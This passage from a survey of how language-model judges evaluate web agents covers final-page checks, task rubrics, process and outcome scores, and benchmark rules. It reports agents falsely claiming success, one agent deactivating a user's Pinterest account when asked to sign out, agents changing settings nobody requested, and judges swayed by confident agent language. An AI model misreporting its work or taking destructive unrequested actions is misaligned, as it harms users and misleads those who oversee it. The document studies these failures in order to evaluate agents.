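For judges of web agents, the risk is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Real web pages rarely contradict common knowledge as absurdly as random replacements do, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell only to 77.1% with plausible replacements. The drop was also smaller for facts that change quickly, such as prices. GPT-5 lost less than three points in every test, so developers can avoid much of the problem by using a recent model. The remaining risk is greatest for facts that seem settled but have changed since the judge's training, such as who runs a company.

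The simplest precaution is to forbid the judge from using outside knowledge. *SearchAtlas* (2026) does this in a prompt for judging search agents. The judge may not solve the question itself and must treat every fact as unknown unless the trajectory supports it.

This goes too far if taken literally. In the hockey case, the judge must know that the Western Conference has a second division, which the screenshots might never mention. The Universal Verifier's distinction between an omission and a supported inference also requires such knowledge, because the judge must decide whether the missing thing commonly exists. The judge should be suspicious of a conference with only one division, but not of a restaurant without online booking. Its instructions should therefore let it use its own knowledge to notice what the agent failed to check, but not as evidence that a claim in the answer is true.

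## Site navigation and content modification: judging the final state of the page

An agent can open a page or change a setting without writing a useful answer, and it can also write a convincing answer when it has failed to do what the user wanted. Pahuja and colleagues therefore tell the judge to examine the action history and the final state of the page for both types of task, and to ignore the agent's response.

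### Why the judge disregards the response

Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *WebSP-Eval*, describe a task on the streaming site Twitch in which the user wanted to let people they follow share their clips. The agent, built on GPT-5.1, searched Google for the steps, explained them to the user and stopped. The explanation may have been correct, but the setting was still off. A judge that looks only at the settings page can't mistake the explanation for the change.

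Agents often falsely claim to have completed a task. In the same study, two researchers classified the causes of 288 failed attempts and counted 135 in which the agent had misread its own actions as a success.

The rule works less well when the agent reports a problem that the page doesn't show. Suppose a user asks for a copy of their personal data, but the site accepts only one request a month and the last one was a week ago. The agent finds no way to submit a request and explains why. A judge that ignores the explanation sees an ordinary settings page with no new request, as if the agent had given up. The judge prompt in *WebSP-Eval* makes an exception that allows the judge to accept the attempt if the agent correctly identifies such a limit on a data request.

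A false message can also harm the user after a correct change. If the agent switches a setting off and then reports that it failed, the user may click the switch and turn the setting back on.

It is safer for the judge to read the agent's response than to ignore it entirely. The response should not count as proof of completion, but the judge can check any problems the agent reports in it against the screenshots.

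### Which page is the right one

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) contains some of the most detailed early rules for judging navigation. The agent tries several actions, a judge scores the pages they lead to, and the agent continues from the most promising one. The judge gives a page 1 for success, 0.5 for a failure that is on the right track, and 0 for any other failure. A high enough score ends the search, so a page that only looks right can make the agent stop too early. Koh and colleagues therefore added more exact criteria to the prompt they adapted from Pan and colleagues.

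Their judge receives the current page's address as well as the latest screenshots. If the task is to open a particular comment or item, the agent must finish on that comment or item's own page, with the matching address. The discussion around the comment doesn't count, and neither does a search page that lists the item. The agent also fails if it only gives the item's name.

The address must be "compatible with the task", which is looser than an exact match. This makes sense on live sites, where the same product page often has several addresses.

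A page can also have the right address but the wrong content. *ProductWebBench* (2026), which tests changes to a website's code, identifies a page by its address, the window size and the actions that led to it. A cart has the same address before and after the agent adds an item, but the user may have wanted only one of those states. A list of cars also keeps the same address when it is filtered, if the site doesn't record the filters there. A judge can therefore use the address to rule out a wrong page, but it needs the screenshot to confirm that the page is right.

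The ban on search pages applies only when the user wants a single item. For "Show me the restaurants near CMU" (a university in Pittsburgh), one of the example tasks Koh and colleagues give their agent, the list of results is the page the user wants.

### "Find" and "show me"

Koh and colleagues' prompt treats "find", "show me" and "navigate to" as signs of a navigation task, and "tell me", "what is" and "list out" as signs of an information-seeking task. An agent asked to find the cheapest dark-coloured guitar should therefore end on that guitar's page.

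Treating "find" as a request for navigation suits benchmarks whose tasks follow that convention, but people also use the word to ask for information. One task in Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark of Xue and colleagues, is "Find the weight of baggage allowance for economy class on Qatar Airways." Under the navigation reading, an agent that opens the baggage page and returns an empty message succeeds, even though the user wants to know the weight and the reply doesn't give it. For another task in the benchmark, finding a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the used-car site CarMax, the listing itself is the natural result.

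To decide whether a task requires an answer or a page, it is better to look at what the user wants found than at the verb. The agent should state a weight, a date or a price in its answer, but open the page for a product, a post or a list of results. WebJudge can't make this distinction because it never receives the final answer, so it treats both kinds of task as navigation. Developers who write their own tasks can avoid the ambiguity by using "open the page for" or "tell me".

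### Filters and sorting

Many navigation tasks ask for a filtered list, and WebJudge's prompt is strict about how the agent produces it. The site must show the filtered results, so an agent that selects a filter but never confirms it has failed. For words such as "cheapest" or "most recent", the agent must use the site's sorting function. Numerical filters have to match the request exactly, and the prompt lists several mismatches that count as failures:

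| Request | Filter the agent set | Effect on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $50 | Less than $25 | Leaves out suitable items |
| $25 to $200 | $0 to $200 | Adds items that are too cheap |
| Exactly 2 beds | 2 or more beds | Adds larger homes |
| Cars from before 2015 | 2000 to 2014 | Leaves out cars from before 2000 |

The agent also isn't allowed to type all the requirements into the search box when the site has filters for them. Three agents searched this way when asked for the lowest-priced Samsung or LG monitors of 27 to 32 inches with a 4K IPS display. A keyword search may return such monitors, but it doesn't guarantee that every result fits or that the first is the cheapest.

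This strictness helps catch a common kind of error. In Xue and colleagues' study, incorrect or missing filters and sorting accounted for 57.7% of the failures of Operator, the best agent they tested. A judge that accepted any plausible list of products would have missed many of these errors.

A judge that applies the rules literally, though, can fail a correct attempt. If a car site has no listings from before 2000, the last filter in the table gives the right list. Some property sites offer only "2 or more beds", so no agent could set the filter the user asked for. WebJudge's prompt for Online-Mind2Web has two exceptions that help in similar cases. An empty list is acceptable if the agent searched correctly, and a filter is unnecessary if the page already displays every available item. The general-purpose version omits both, and a developer who uses it should probably restore them.

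### Typed, submitted, saved and still there after reloading

For content modification, Koh and colleagues add that the agent must actually commit the change. If it writes a review but doesn't click the button to post it, the attempt is a failure. A change can pass through four stages, each of which requires different evidence:

| Stage | Evidence in the record | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
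| Typed or selected | A screenshot shows the new text or setting. | The site discards it when the agent leaves the page. |
| Submitted | The action history includes a click on "Save" or "Post". | The site rejects it, perhaps because a required field is empty. |
| Acknowledged as saved | The next page shows a confirmation, or the comment appears in the thread. | The site has stored a different value. |
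| Still there after reloading | A screenshot taken after reloading shows the new value. | The site doesn't act on the setting. |

Agents sometimes change a setting without saving it. In *WebSP-Eval*, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro to disable two kinds of email notification on the game shop Steam. It unticked the right boxes and reported that it had finished, but it never scrolled down to "Save Changes". GPT-5 Mini made the same mistake when it switched off automatic video playback on Reddit.

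These attempts are hard to judge because many sites save a setting as soon as the user clicks it. If the screenshot doesn't show a save button, the judge might reasonably infer that Steam also saves settings immediately. A screenshot of the whole page would show the button.

*EchoPath* (2026) describes a memory system for agents that operate computers. Its judge compares the screenshots before and after each action and reports whether the action succeeded, made progress, is still pending or met an obstacle. Progress is a useful intermediate category. If a "Save" dialog opens, for example, the action has only made progress, because the file isn't saved until the agent confirms the dialog.

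Even a confirmation doesn't prove that the site saved the right value. In an example from *LiveUIBench* (2026), a user wanted medium priority for a wetland sensor. The interface acknowledged the update and displayed "Normal". But the priority in the saved record was low, and it was still low after a refresh.

Reloading the page catches some of these problems. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of an agent that edits a record's title, saves it and sees the new title, but finds the old one after reloading. The user's goal hasn't been met, so the outcome label should be failure. But the site may be at fault, in which case a process score shouldn't penalise the agent. The report recommends first checking that the agent completed the edit and the save, because the mismatch could also come from the agent's actions or from the test.

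Agents seldom reload a page just to help the judge. Once the agent stops, the developer can have software reload the page in the same logged-in session and add the new screenshot to the record. This adds one page load and one image.

### Switching off one privacy setting

Suppose that a user asks the agent to stop their profile from appearing in search results. The account page has a switch for this, another switch that controls whether others can see when the user is online, and a "Save" button at the bottom. The attempt could go in several ways:

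| Setting at the start | What the agent does | Setting at the end | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Sees that it is off and stops | Off | Success |
| Off | Clicks the switch once and saves | On | Failure |
| Off | Clicks the switch twice and saves | Off | Success |
| On | Clicks the switch twice and saves | On | Failure |
| On | Clicks the switch once and leaves without saving | On | Failure |
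| On | Switches off both settings and saves | Off | Failure |

An agent asked to turn off a setting should do nothing if the setting is already off. A judge that looks for a change in the action history could mark this attempt as a failure, so its prompt should say that an unchanged setting can be correct. Ramesh and colleagues include such an instruction.

The two attempts with a double click have identical action histories but opposite verdicts, so the judge needs a screenshot from before the first click, or at least a clear one from after the last. If the site had no "Save" button, the double click that began with the setting off would have briefly made the profile searchable. Most users would probably accept that, but it would matter more for a switch that publishes something or sends a message.

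The wording of a switch can reverse its meaning. On one site in *WebSP-Eval*, the setting to opt out of the sale of personal data was already on. Gemini 2.5 Pro clicked it, which opted the user back in. A judge that associates privacy with switches being off could make the same mistake.

In the last row, the agent did what the user asked but also hid their online status. Koh and colleagues' prompt doesn't cover this case, and a judge that checks only the requested setting would pass the agent. It's better to judge this a failure, because the agent changed a setting without the user knowing. An agent in *WebSP-Eval* made a similar error with Steam's cookie settings. The user wanted to allow cookies from YouTube but block those from two other services, and the agent allowed all three.

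*ComponentBench* (2026) uses scripts that check for an equally specific result. In one task, the agent must filter a table of invoices for late payments in euros and click that table's own "Apply" button. Filtering either of the two similar tables next to it, for orders and payouts, doesn't count.

A judge that looks only at the final state can also miss serious damage. A user asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to sign out of the image-sharing site Pinterest. The agent couldn't find the option, so it deactivated the account. This does sign the user out, and the last page may look much like an ordinary sign-out, so the judge has to read the actions to find out what happened. The prompt in *WebSP-Eval* requires the judge to mention any destructive action explicitly.

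### *WebSP-Eval*: real accounts and controlled starting states

When an agent succeeds in a test of account settings, the setting stays changed, so the next agent finds the task already done and could pass without doing anything. Most other web tasks don't have this problem.

Ramesh and colleagues solved this with a browser extension that records a person's clicks on a settings page. Before each attempt, software replays the recording to put the setting into the required state. Their benchmark has 138 tasks on 28 live websites, mostly with test accounts. Sixty-two of the tasks have two versions, one that starts with the setting on and one that starts with it off, which brings the total to 200 versions.

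Three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, judge each attempt by majority vote. They receive all the screenshots, the agent's log and a human-written list of correct steps for the task. The judges must trust the screenshots over the log and check that the agent clicked the save button if there was one. They may accept different steps that lead to the same result.

To test the judges, the researchers labelled 200 attempts by hand. The reported precision and recall imply these counts:

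| | Judges pass | Judges fail | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People say success | 109 | 6 | 115 |
| People say failure | 3 | 82 | 85 |

The judges in *WebSP-Eval* agreed with people on 95.5% of attempts, with a false positive rate of 3.5% and a false negative rate of 5.2%. This is much better than Explorer's judge, which passed a quarter of the failed attempts. But the *WebSP-Eval* judges were given the correct steps, which a judge of arbitrary requests wouldn't have. *WebSP-Eval* also chose its three judge models by their results on these same 200 attempts, so the figures probably overstate the judges' accuracy a little.

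Combining the three models' votes added little. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 94.5% alone, only two attempts below the combined vote.

The researchers examined ten remaining errors, and eight involved small controls such as checkboxes and switches. In one, the judge couldn't tell which colour meant "on". Adding the accessibility tree might help, but the study didn't test this.

The researchers later reviewed 315 attempts that had counted as failures and found a somewhat higher error rate: 27, about 9%, had actually succeeded. They didn't similarly review the attempts that had passed.

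The best agent, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded in 82.5% of the 200 versions when it had to find the settings page itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash managed 53% and the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B 20%. The tasks with two starting states show how much the starting state matters:

| Model | Solved from both states | Only when it started on | Only when it started off | Solved from neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
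| Gemini 3 Pro | 47 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 | 19 | 8 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 17 | 9 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 25 |

Most of these tasks involve switching something off, so an agent usually has to click if the setting is initially on. If the benchmark had used only that starting state, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have solved 41 of the 62 tasks (66%), but it solved only 22 (35%) from both starting states. Many agents apparently click the switch because the task mentions it, without checking its current position. Each model had only one try at each version, so chance accounts for part of the gap. GPT-5.1 did slightly better when the setting was initially off.

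*WebSP-Eval* counts any attempt that reaches the limit of 20 actions or ten minutes as a failure, even if the agent has already changed the setting as the user wanted. On the software site Docker, GPT-5 Mini set the cookies as requested, then opened and closed the cookie notice until it ran out of steps. It reached a limit in 81 of the 200 versions, including this one.

All these results concern what the website displays. Ramesh and colleagues didn't test whether a site stops tracking someone who has opted out, which would require analysing the data it sends and receives.

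### Saved changes with the wrong values

The agents in *WebSP-Eval* use models from 2025, and newer ones make fewer mistakes with buttons and switches. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports a test with 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents worked only from screenshots, and a program checked the saved files. The three best models scored 98%. Five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and the small Claude Haiku 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving.

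Misread values caused most of the remaining errors, and between 48% and 100% of the lost points in each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited. An agent might copy a wrong number into a cell and then save the file correctly. The agents rarely noticed their mistakes. Of 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 ended with the agent reporting that the work was done and mentioning no limitations.

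If an agent misreads a digit and saves the wrong value, a judge that only checks for the click on "Save" would pass the attempt. The judge has to compare the saved value with the one in the source, and it may misread the same digit if it works from the same screenshots as the agent. An accessibility tree is unlikely to help much, because spreadsheet programs like this draw much of their interface as an image and the page's HTML doesn't contain the cells. When the task produces a file, the developer should have a program open it and check the contents.

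### Strict about saving, lenient about paying

A judge that applies these criteria fails an agent that leaves a setting unsaved, but under the pending-purchase rule it passes an agent that leaves a sofa in the cart, even though both agents stopped one click before finishing.

The difference makes sense because paying for a sofa spends the user's money, while saving a notification setting is free and the user can reverse it in seconds. The agent therefore has no reason to stop before saving. An unsaved setting also usually disappears when the page closes, while a full cart often remains until the user returns.

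However, posting a product review or forum comment is more like making a purchase, because other people may read it before anyone deletes it. The rule that an unposted review is a failure comes from a sandbox, where the agent can post without consequences. On a live site, the same rule would reward an agent for publishing invented reviews.

A developer should therefore decide how far the agent must go based on what the last click does. For private settings on a test account, the judge can require the agent to save. For public posts, the agent can stop with the text ready and the right product or thread open, or software can intercept the final request, as in ClawBench. If software intercepts the request, the judge needs that request as evidence, because the page will never show the post.

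## Tasks that mix types, are blocked or cannot be done

Each of the four types of task has its own criteria, so the judge needs the task's type to apply the right ones. Pahuja and colleagues' prompt leaves the judge to choose the type, and that choice can decide the verdict.

### A comparison that ended in the cart

Rosset and colleagues describe a user who wanted to compare shipping options and delivery times for a coolant sensor at Amazon and AutoZone. The agent put the sensor in the cart. If the judge treats the task as a transaction, it will count the attempt as a success. If it treats the task as information seeking, the verdict depends on whether the final answer gives the shipping costs and delivery times. The sensor in the cart is then a side effect, meaning a lasting change that the user didn't ask for.

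A careful judge would choose information seeking, since the prompt lists comparisons of map routes under that type. But it could still reach the wrong verdict, because the lines that accept a full cart or a checkout page are in a separate list at the end of the prompt. Nothing there limits them to transactions, so read literally, they apply to the sensor too. A developer who uses this prompt should move them into the criterion for transactions.

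The Universal Verifier gave the attempt 12 of 20 points, including 0 of 2 for the unrequested item. If those 2 possible points were excluded, the score would be 12/18, or 0.67, so the agent also lost points on the comparison.

Some tasks belong to two types. In the face-wash task, the user wants a magazine's recommendation and then the product. A judge that treats this as information seeking could pass an agent that only names the face wash, and one that treats it as a transaction could pass an agent that put the wrong face wash in the cart. Awadallah and colleagues created such tasks on purpose, for example finding a recipe and then buying its ingredients. The judge should apply the criterion for each part's type and pass the agent only if it meets all of them.

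Other requests fit no type. When Awadallah and colleagues had a model propose tasks without strict criteria, up to 29% were impossible to carry out or verify. These included making a phone call, booking a flight without a destination, and reading a blog with no question to answer. A judge limited to "success" or "failure" will still give a verdict on such tasks, so it is better to remove them before the agent starts.

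People can also disagree about a task's type. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task to search for the latest preprints about quantum computing. Some annotators may accept the attempt once the agent has run the search, while others may expect the agent to name a preprint in its answer.

### Writing a rubric for one task

The judge can use a rubric written for the specific task instead of choosing a task type. The coolant-sensor rubric, for example, can give points for each shop's shipping costs and delivery times.

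A language model usually writes the rubric, and it can write a bad one. Rosset and colleagues developed four rules to prevent this.

1. **Write the criteria before reading the trajectory.** In early versions, one model call wrote the rubric and scored the attempt. The model tended to choose criteria that it knew the agent could meet. In the later version, the model that writes the rubric receives only the task.
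2. **Make the criteria independent.** Suppose a rubric gives points for identifying the right neighbourhood and for searching for hotels there. An agent that picks the wrong neighbourhood would lose both sets of points for one mistake. The verifier therefore scores the hotel search by whether it made sense given the neighbourhood the agent had picked.
3. **Mark conditional criteria.** If the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones, the agent can't be expected to buy both. The verifier decides which criterion applies after looking at what the shop had.
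4. **Add nothing that the user didn't ask for.** Rosset and colleagues call such additions phantom criteria.

Scoring each criterion independently has a drawback. In the task about the singer with the longest last name, the agent lost points for choosing Timberlake but got full marks for reporting the net worth of the singer it chose. The separate scores help a developer find the mistake, but the user still gets the wrong person's net worth.

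Phantom criteria can turn a good attempt into a failure. One user wanted a live music event in Nashville on the coming Saturday from Eventbrite, and then songs on Spotify by any of the performers. An early version of the verifier and the improved one scored the same attempt like this:

| Criterion | Early rubric | Improved rubric |
|---|---:|---:|
| Event name, date, time and venue | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Ticket price | 0/1 | – |
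| Link to the event | 0/1 | – |
| Names of the performers | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Search for an artist on Spotify | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Song titles | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Spotify links | 0/1 | – |
| Total | 5/9 = 0.56 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

The agent earned five points both times. It failed under the early rubric because it left out a ticket price and links that the user never requested. Its improved score is above 0.8, the verifier's threshold for success.

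The improved rubric still has some of the same problem, because it requires three to five songs per artist when the user only asked for songs. This agent found enough, but an agent that found only two and lost that point would have scored 4/6, or 0.67, and failed.

Removing phantom criteria isn't always enough either. In another example, the user wanted the coffee shop closest to the cheapest well-rated hotel in Jakarta. The attempt scored 2 of 8 on the early rubric, partly because the agent hadn't reported the hotel's price and address. Without those two criteria it would have scored 2 of 4, still a failure. It scored 9 of 9 on the improved rubric because the agent also got credit for finding the hotel, which had earned it nothing on the early one.

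### Process score and outcome label

Besides the process score, the Universal Verifier returns an outcome label, a yes-or-no verdict on whether the user's goal was achieved.

The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

process score = Σ earned points / Σ maximum points,

where both sums include only the criteria that apply. These are all the unconditional criteria and any conditional ones whose condition holds.

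In the AirAsia window-seat task, direct flights existed, so the criterion for the seat price counted, and the score was

(2 + 7 + 1) / (2 + 7 + 4) = 10/13 = 0.77.

This score is just below the threshold and depends heavily on how the model distributed the points. If the seat price had been worth 2 points and the agent had earned none of them, the score would have been 9/11, or 0.82. The attempt would have counted as a process success even though the agent never gave the price, the only thing the user wanted to know.

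The outcome label is meant to catch such cases, because it depends on what the user ends up with. Rosset and colleagues base it on the user's main intention. For example, someone who asks for a restaurant table through Resy probably won't mind getting it through OpenTable unless they have said otherwise.

The two results differ most clearly when an environment blocker, an obstacle outside the agent's control, stops the agent. Applied to a few cases, the rules give these results:

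| What happens | Process score | Outcome label |
|---|---|---|
| A CAPTCHA blocks the site, and the agent reports it. | No deduction | Failure |
| The product is out of stock, and the agent reports it. | No deduction | Failure |
| The restaurant the user wanted to book has closed down, and the agent reports it. | No deduction | Failure |
| The site is blocked, but the agent gets the correct result another way. | No deduction | Success |
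| The agent finishes the task but adds an unrequested warranty. | Deduction that depends on how serious the extra is | Failure |

If the user had only asked whether the restaurant was open, the agent's report that it was closed would be the answer, and the outcome should be success. The same applies when the user says what to do if something isn't available, as in the AirAsia task.

An agent that finds a product out of stock and buys a similar one without telling the user has made an avoidable mistake and should lose process points as well. It should have reported the problem or asked the user about the alternative.

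The rules are less clear about an agent that meets a blocker, tries another route and fails again. Rosset and colleagues reserve full process credit for agents that report the blocker without attempting an alternative, but they also penalise giving up after a single failed attempt. Taken literally, these rules could give an agent a lower score for trying harder. A developer should probably give full credit for any reasonable attempt at another route if the agent reports the result honestly.

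When a request leaves out something essential, such as the destination of a flight, an agent that asks the user for it succeeds on both measures, while an agent that guesses fails if the guess is wrong. Asking only works if someone can answer. In automated tests of Fara-1.5, Awadallah and colleagues answer every question with a fixed message telling the agent to continue without inventing anything, and the judge gives no points for asking.

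In a later version of the verifier, the process score can affect the outcome result, because the model that decides the outcome also receives that score. If the score is at least 95%, the model has to name a specific critical problem before it can rule the attempt a failure. A CAPTCHA that left the user with nothing would presumably count as such a problem.

*Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, judges each rubric item with a separate model call and fails the item if a CAPTCHA or denied access prevented the agent from meeting it. A low rubric score can therefore reflect blocking by the website as well as the agent's mistakes. *MyPCBench* (2026) uses the same judge and reports both the weighted share of items that the agent met and the share of tasks in which it met every item. An agent that met nine of ten equally weighted items in every task would score 90% on the first measure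 and 0% on the second.

Requiring full points on every item is a simple way to get a strict verdict from a rubric, but it makes phantom criteria more harmful. This rule would have failed the Nashville attempt even with the improved rubric, because the agent got only 2 of 3 points for the event details.

### Training, leaderboards and products

The process score has a clear advantage for selecting training data. If the agent did everything right until a CAPTCHA appeared, the attempt is still a good example to imitate, but a filter based on the outcome would discard it.

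Rosset and colleagues tested this by training the open-weight model Qwen-3-VL-8B on attempts selected in three ways. They kept the number of attempts equal and measured the trained models' success rates on two benchmarks:

| Training attempts | Selected by | Online-Mind2Web | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 3,000 | Older verifier | 20% | 41% |
| 3,000 | Outcome label | 24% | 44% |
| 3,000 | Process score | 28% | 45% |
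| 9,000 | Older verifier | 25% | 46% |
| 9,000 | Outcome label | 29% | 49% |
| 9,000 | Process score | 29% | 52% |

Selecting by process score was at least as good in every comparison, but the differences were small. The 4-point lead on Online-Mind2Web is about 12 of its 300 tasks, and it disappeared with more training data. Rosset and colleagues were somewhat surprised by the result and suspect that the 80% threshold helped by letting in attempts with minor imperfections.

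Awadallah and colleagues use the same threshold to select training data from live websites for Fara-1.5. They also reject attempts that waste too many steps or go past a critical point without permission. On simulated sites they built, they compare the database before and after the attempt, and a judge checks that the agent made the intended change and no other. They prefer this method whenever they can simulate the task.

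For a leaderboard, the outcome label is the better main figure because readers will take "success" to mean that the user got what they wanted. It is the default for WebTailBench, the benchmark that Awadallah and colleagues released with Fara-7B. The choice matters even for the ranking, as the results on the updated version show:

| Agent | Process success | Outcome success |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent built on GPT-5.4 | 79.6% | 57.4% |
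| Fara-1.5, 27B | 72.9% | 40.2% |
| Agent built on o3 | 69.5% | 35.0% |
| Agent built on GPT-5 | 69.2% | 45.1% |
| Fara-1.5, 9B | 64.5% | 32.3% |

The larger Fara-1.5 model scores higher than the GPT-5 agent on process but lower on outcome. The o3 and GPT-5 agents have nearly the same process score, but their outcome scores differ by ten points.

An agent can reach 0.8 on the rubric and still make a mistake that ruins the result, such as choosing the wrong date, so the gap between the columns is not the share of attempts that websites blocked. To count the failures caused by blockers, a developer has to look at why each attempt failed.

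For a product, the outcome also matters most, but the developer needs to know whether the agent caused each failure. If most failures with high process scores end at login pages, letting users sign in may help more than a better model.

The number of blocked attempts also depends on the test setup. When Awadallah and colleagues produced the training data for Fara-7B, 9% of their attempts to buy a single item passed verification. With Browserbase, a service that hosts browser sessions and reduces blocking, 35% passed. The tasks may not have been identical, but the difference is larger than the gap between many agents on a leaderboard.

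A published success rate should also state the retry rule, because retries can change the rate even when the agent's ability stays the same. Awadallah and colleagues repeat an attempt up to five times after an environment error, such as a dropped connection, but never repeat one that finished with a wrong result. If environment errors struck 30% of attempts at random, a single try would lose 30% of the tasks, while six tries would lose fewer than 0.1%.

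### *Emergence WebVoyager*: agreeing on the rules first

Akkil and colleagues examined all 643 tasks in the WebVoyager benchmark and found that developers had tested their agents under different rules. The developers of Wilbur and Agent-E counted CAPTCHAs as failures, while most others didn't report how they handled them. The developers of Browser Use removed 55 tasks as impossible, although many were only difficult. Skyvern's developers made some tasks easier, for example by changing a request for a five-star cookie recipe to a request for one with at least 4.5 stars.

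In Browser Use's evaluation, people also reviewed the attempts that the automatic judge had marked as failed or unknown, but not those it had passed. This can only raise the reported success rate. In the earlier example of 100 attempts, correcting only the failures would raise the reported rate from 52% to 58%, even though the true rate is 40%.

Their revised benchmark has 535 tasks and fixes the rules in advance:

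- **Wording:** A task that said "book" but only required the agent to find a hotel now says "find". This removes the choice between a transaction and an information-seeking task.
- **Website:** Each task names the site, and an agent that finishes the task elsewhere fails.
- **Dates:** A script sets travel dates a fixed number of days after the test, because dates further ahead can require more clicks in a calendar.
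- **Blockers:** A person may step in only to deal with a CAPTCHA on a site the task requires. The tester may repeat an attempt after an outage or other external problem, but not after the agent's own error, including a bug in its software.

Two researchers review each attempt against written criteria for that task. They agreed on 95.9% of the verdicts. If each researcher's pass rate was close to the overall success rate, that agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.9. The criteria include acceptable variations of the answer, so they work much like a rubric, except that people wrote them.

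OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original benchmark. Its success rate ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Akkil and colleagues also changed the tasks. They considered about 15% of the original tasks too easy and replaced tasks that hardly required the web, and about 10% of the new benchmark is more demanding. We can roughly estimate how much this could explain. If Operator had solved all the easy tasks, it must have solved about 85% of the rest to reach 87% overall. If the new benchmark had no easy tasks and Operator failed every demanding one, it would then score about 0.9 × 85%, or 76%. Even these extreme assumptions leave a gap of about 8 points unexplained. The stricter rules may account for some of it, but so could changes to the websites or to Operator.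 OpenAI also removed an unknown number of tasks and didn't explain how it had judged the rest.

The rule about websites conflicts with the outcome label of Rosset and colleagues, which accepts a correct result from another source. Akkil and colleagues point out that companies often restrict an agent to approved sites, and the strict rule makes sense there. A person who wants a restaurant table may not care which site the agent uses. The judge should at least check whether the other site can provide the same thing, since an Amazon page can't show what AutoZone charges for shipping.

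### Fixed types or task rubrics

Fixed types require little work, and the judge applies the same rules to every task. A developer can read the whole prompt in a few minutes and see, for example, that its lines about carts aren't limited to transactions. Checking WebTailBench's 609 rubrics for similar mistakes takes far longer.

Rubrics are more precise, and some evidence suggests that they improve verdicts. *WebGym* (2026), a training environment for web agents, compared judges with and without a task rubric on 80 attempts that people had labelled. The rubric improved accuracy and precision for all three models tested. *AdaRubric* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.77 when the criteria were task-specific and 0.46 when they were fixed. But its fixed criteria were general qualities such as helpfulness and fluency, which are a much weaker guide than the four types. Neither comparison used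 the four-type prompt, so how much a rubric would improve on it is unknown.

Writing the rubric takes little compute. In the Universal Verifier's example, only two of the 65 model calls were for writing and checking it. Most of the compute goes to looking for evidence on each criterion separately. The judge in *MyPCBench* rereads the entire trajectory for every rubric item, and its rubrics average 6.5 items.

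The model may also write different criteria each time it generates a rubric. Rosset and colleagues' verifier varied in how well it agreed with people even when the prompts stayed the same, and they attribute much of that variation to changes in the rubrics. Two agents tested on the same task could face different requirements, and one might fail only because its rubric was stricter.

A benchmark can avoid this by saving one rubric per task and using it for every agent, as WebTailBench does. People can then correct the rubrics before the test, but the rubrics still need maintenance. Many of WebTailBench's tasks had dates that expired in November 2025, and Awadallah and colleagues had to revise the tasks and rubrics in May 2026.

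Saved and checked rubrics are worth the work for a benchmark that many developers will use. Nobody can check every rubric when thousands of new requests each run once, but the four types are a reasonable starting point if the developer lets the judge assign a type to each part of a request and adds a third verdict for tasks that a blocker stopped. The developer can then write rubrics for the requests that matter most or that the types handle badly.

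## Why judges pass failed attempts and fail good ones

A judge can give the wrong verdict even when it has a suitable criterion and the right screenshots. Some causes of error occur with every type of task. Several lead the judge to pass an attempt because it looks finished, while others lead it to fail attempts that would satisfy the user.

### Taking the agent's word

Lù and Kazemnejad examined a GPT-4o judge's mistakes and described four common kinds. In one, called a grounding mismatch, the agent misreads the page and the judge repeats the misreading, as it did with the product from the wrong row.

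Misleading reasoning is similar, except that the agent claims to have done something it hasn't. In one office task, the user wanted a search filter for a particular ID. The agent tried several times without success, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated this claim and passed the attempt, although the page had no filter.

The judge can also miss a detail of the instruction. One user wanted to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent put Cocoa Puffs in the cart, told the user it had found the cereal, and stopped. The judge incorrectly wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" it. Explorer's judge could have passed this attempt under the pending-purchase rule, but here the agent was working in a sandbox and could have placed the order.

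In the last kind of mistake, the judge overlooks an action that the agent misused. One agent had to find the shortest driving time from an animal shelter in Pittsburgh to Schenley Park. It displayed the time on the screen, then ended the attempt by reporting the task as impossible. The judge saw the time and passed the attempt, although the user never received an answer.

Hiding the agent's reasoning from the judge would prevent only some of these errors. In the cereal case, the agent never said that it had bought anything, so the judge made up the purchase. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that, for agents that call tools instead of using a browser, judges were less likely to suspect a failure when the agent used confident language, whatever the real outcome. In one benchmark, the agents wrote no closing messages, and the judges treated long sequences of calls as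 evidence of completion, even when none of the calls had changed anything.

Lù and Kazemnejad give examples but no proportions. For phone agents, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, counted the causes. They ran five judge designs on 931 attempts that people had labelled, and examined the cases where at least four of the five were wrong. They did this with two different models behind the judges:

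| Model | Failures passed | Successes failed | Most common causes |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 71 | 7 | Ignoring a constraint (27), accepting partial completion (27), superficial match (17) |
| GPT-5-mini | 18 | 30 | Relying on the last screenshot (12), unfamiliar form of success (9), superficial match (8), change not visible (7) |

The Qwen judges mostly missed details of the instruction, such as the word "nearest" in a request for a parking lot. Ignored constraints and partial completion together account for 54 of their 78 errors. The GPT-5-mini judges used the same five designs but more often failed good attempts, so the direction of the errors depended heavily on the model. These errors come only from the hardest cases, and the proportions among all errors may differ.

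### Agreement bias

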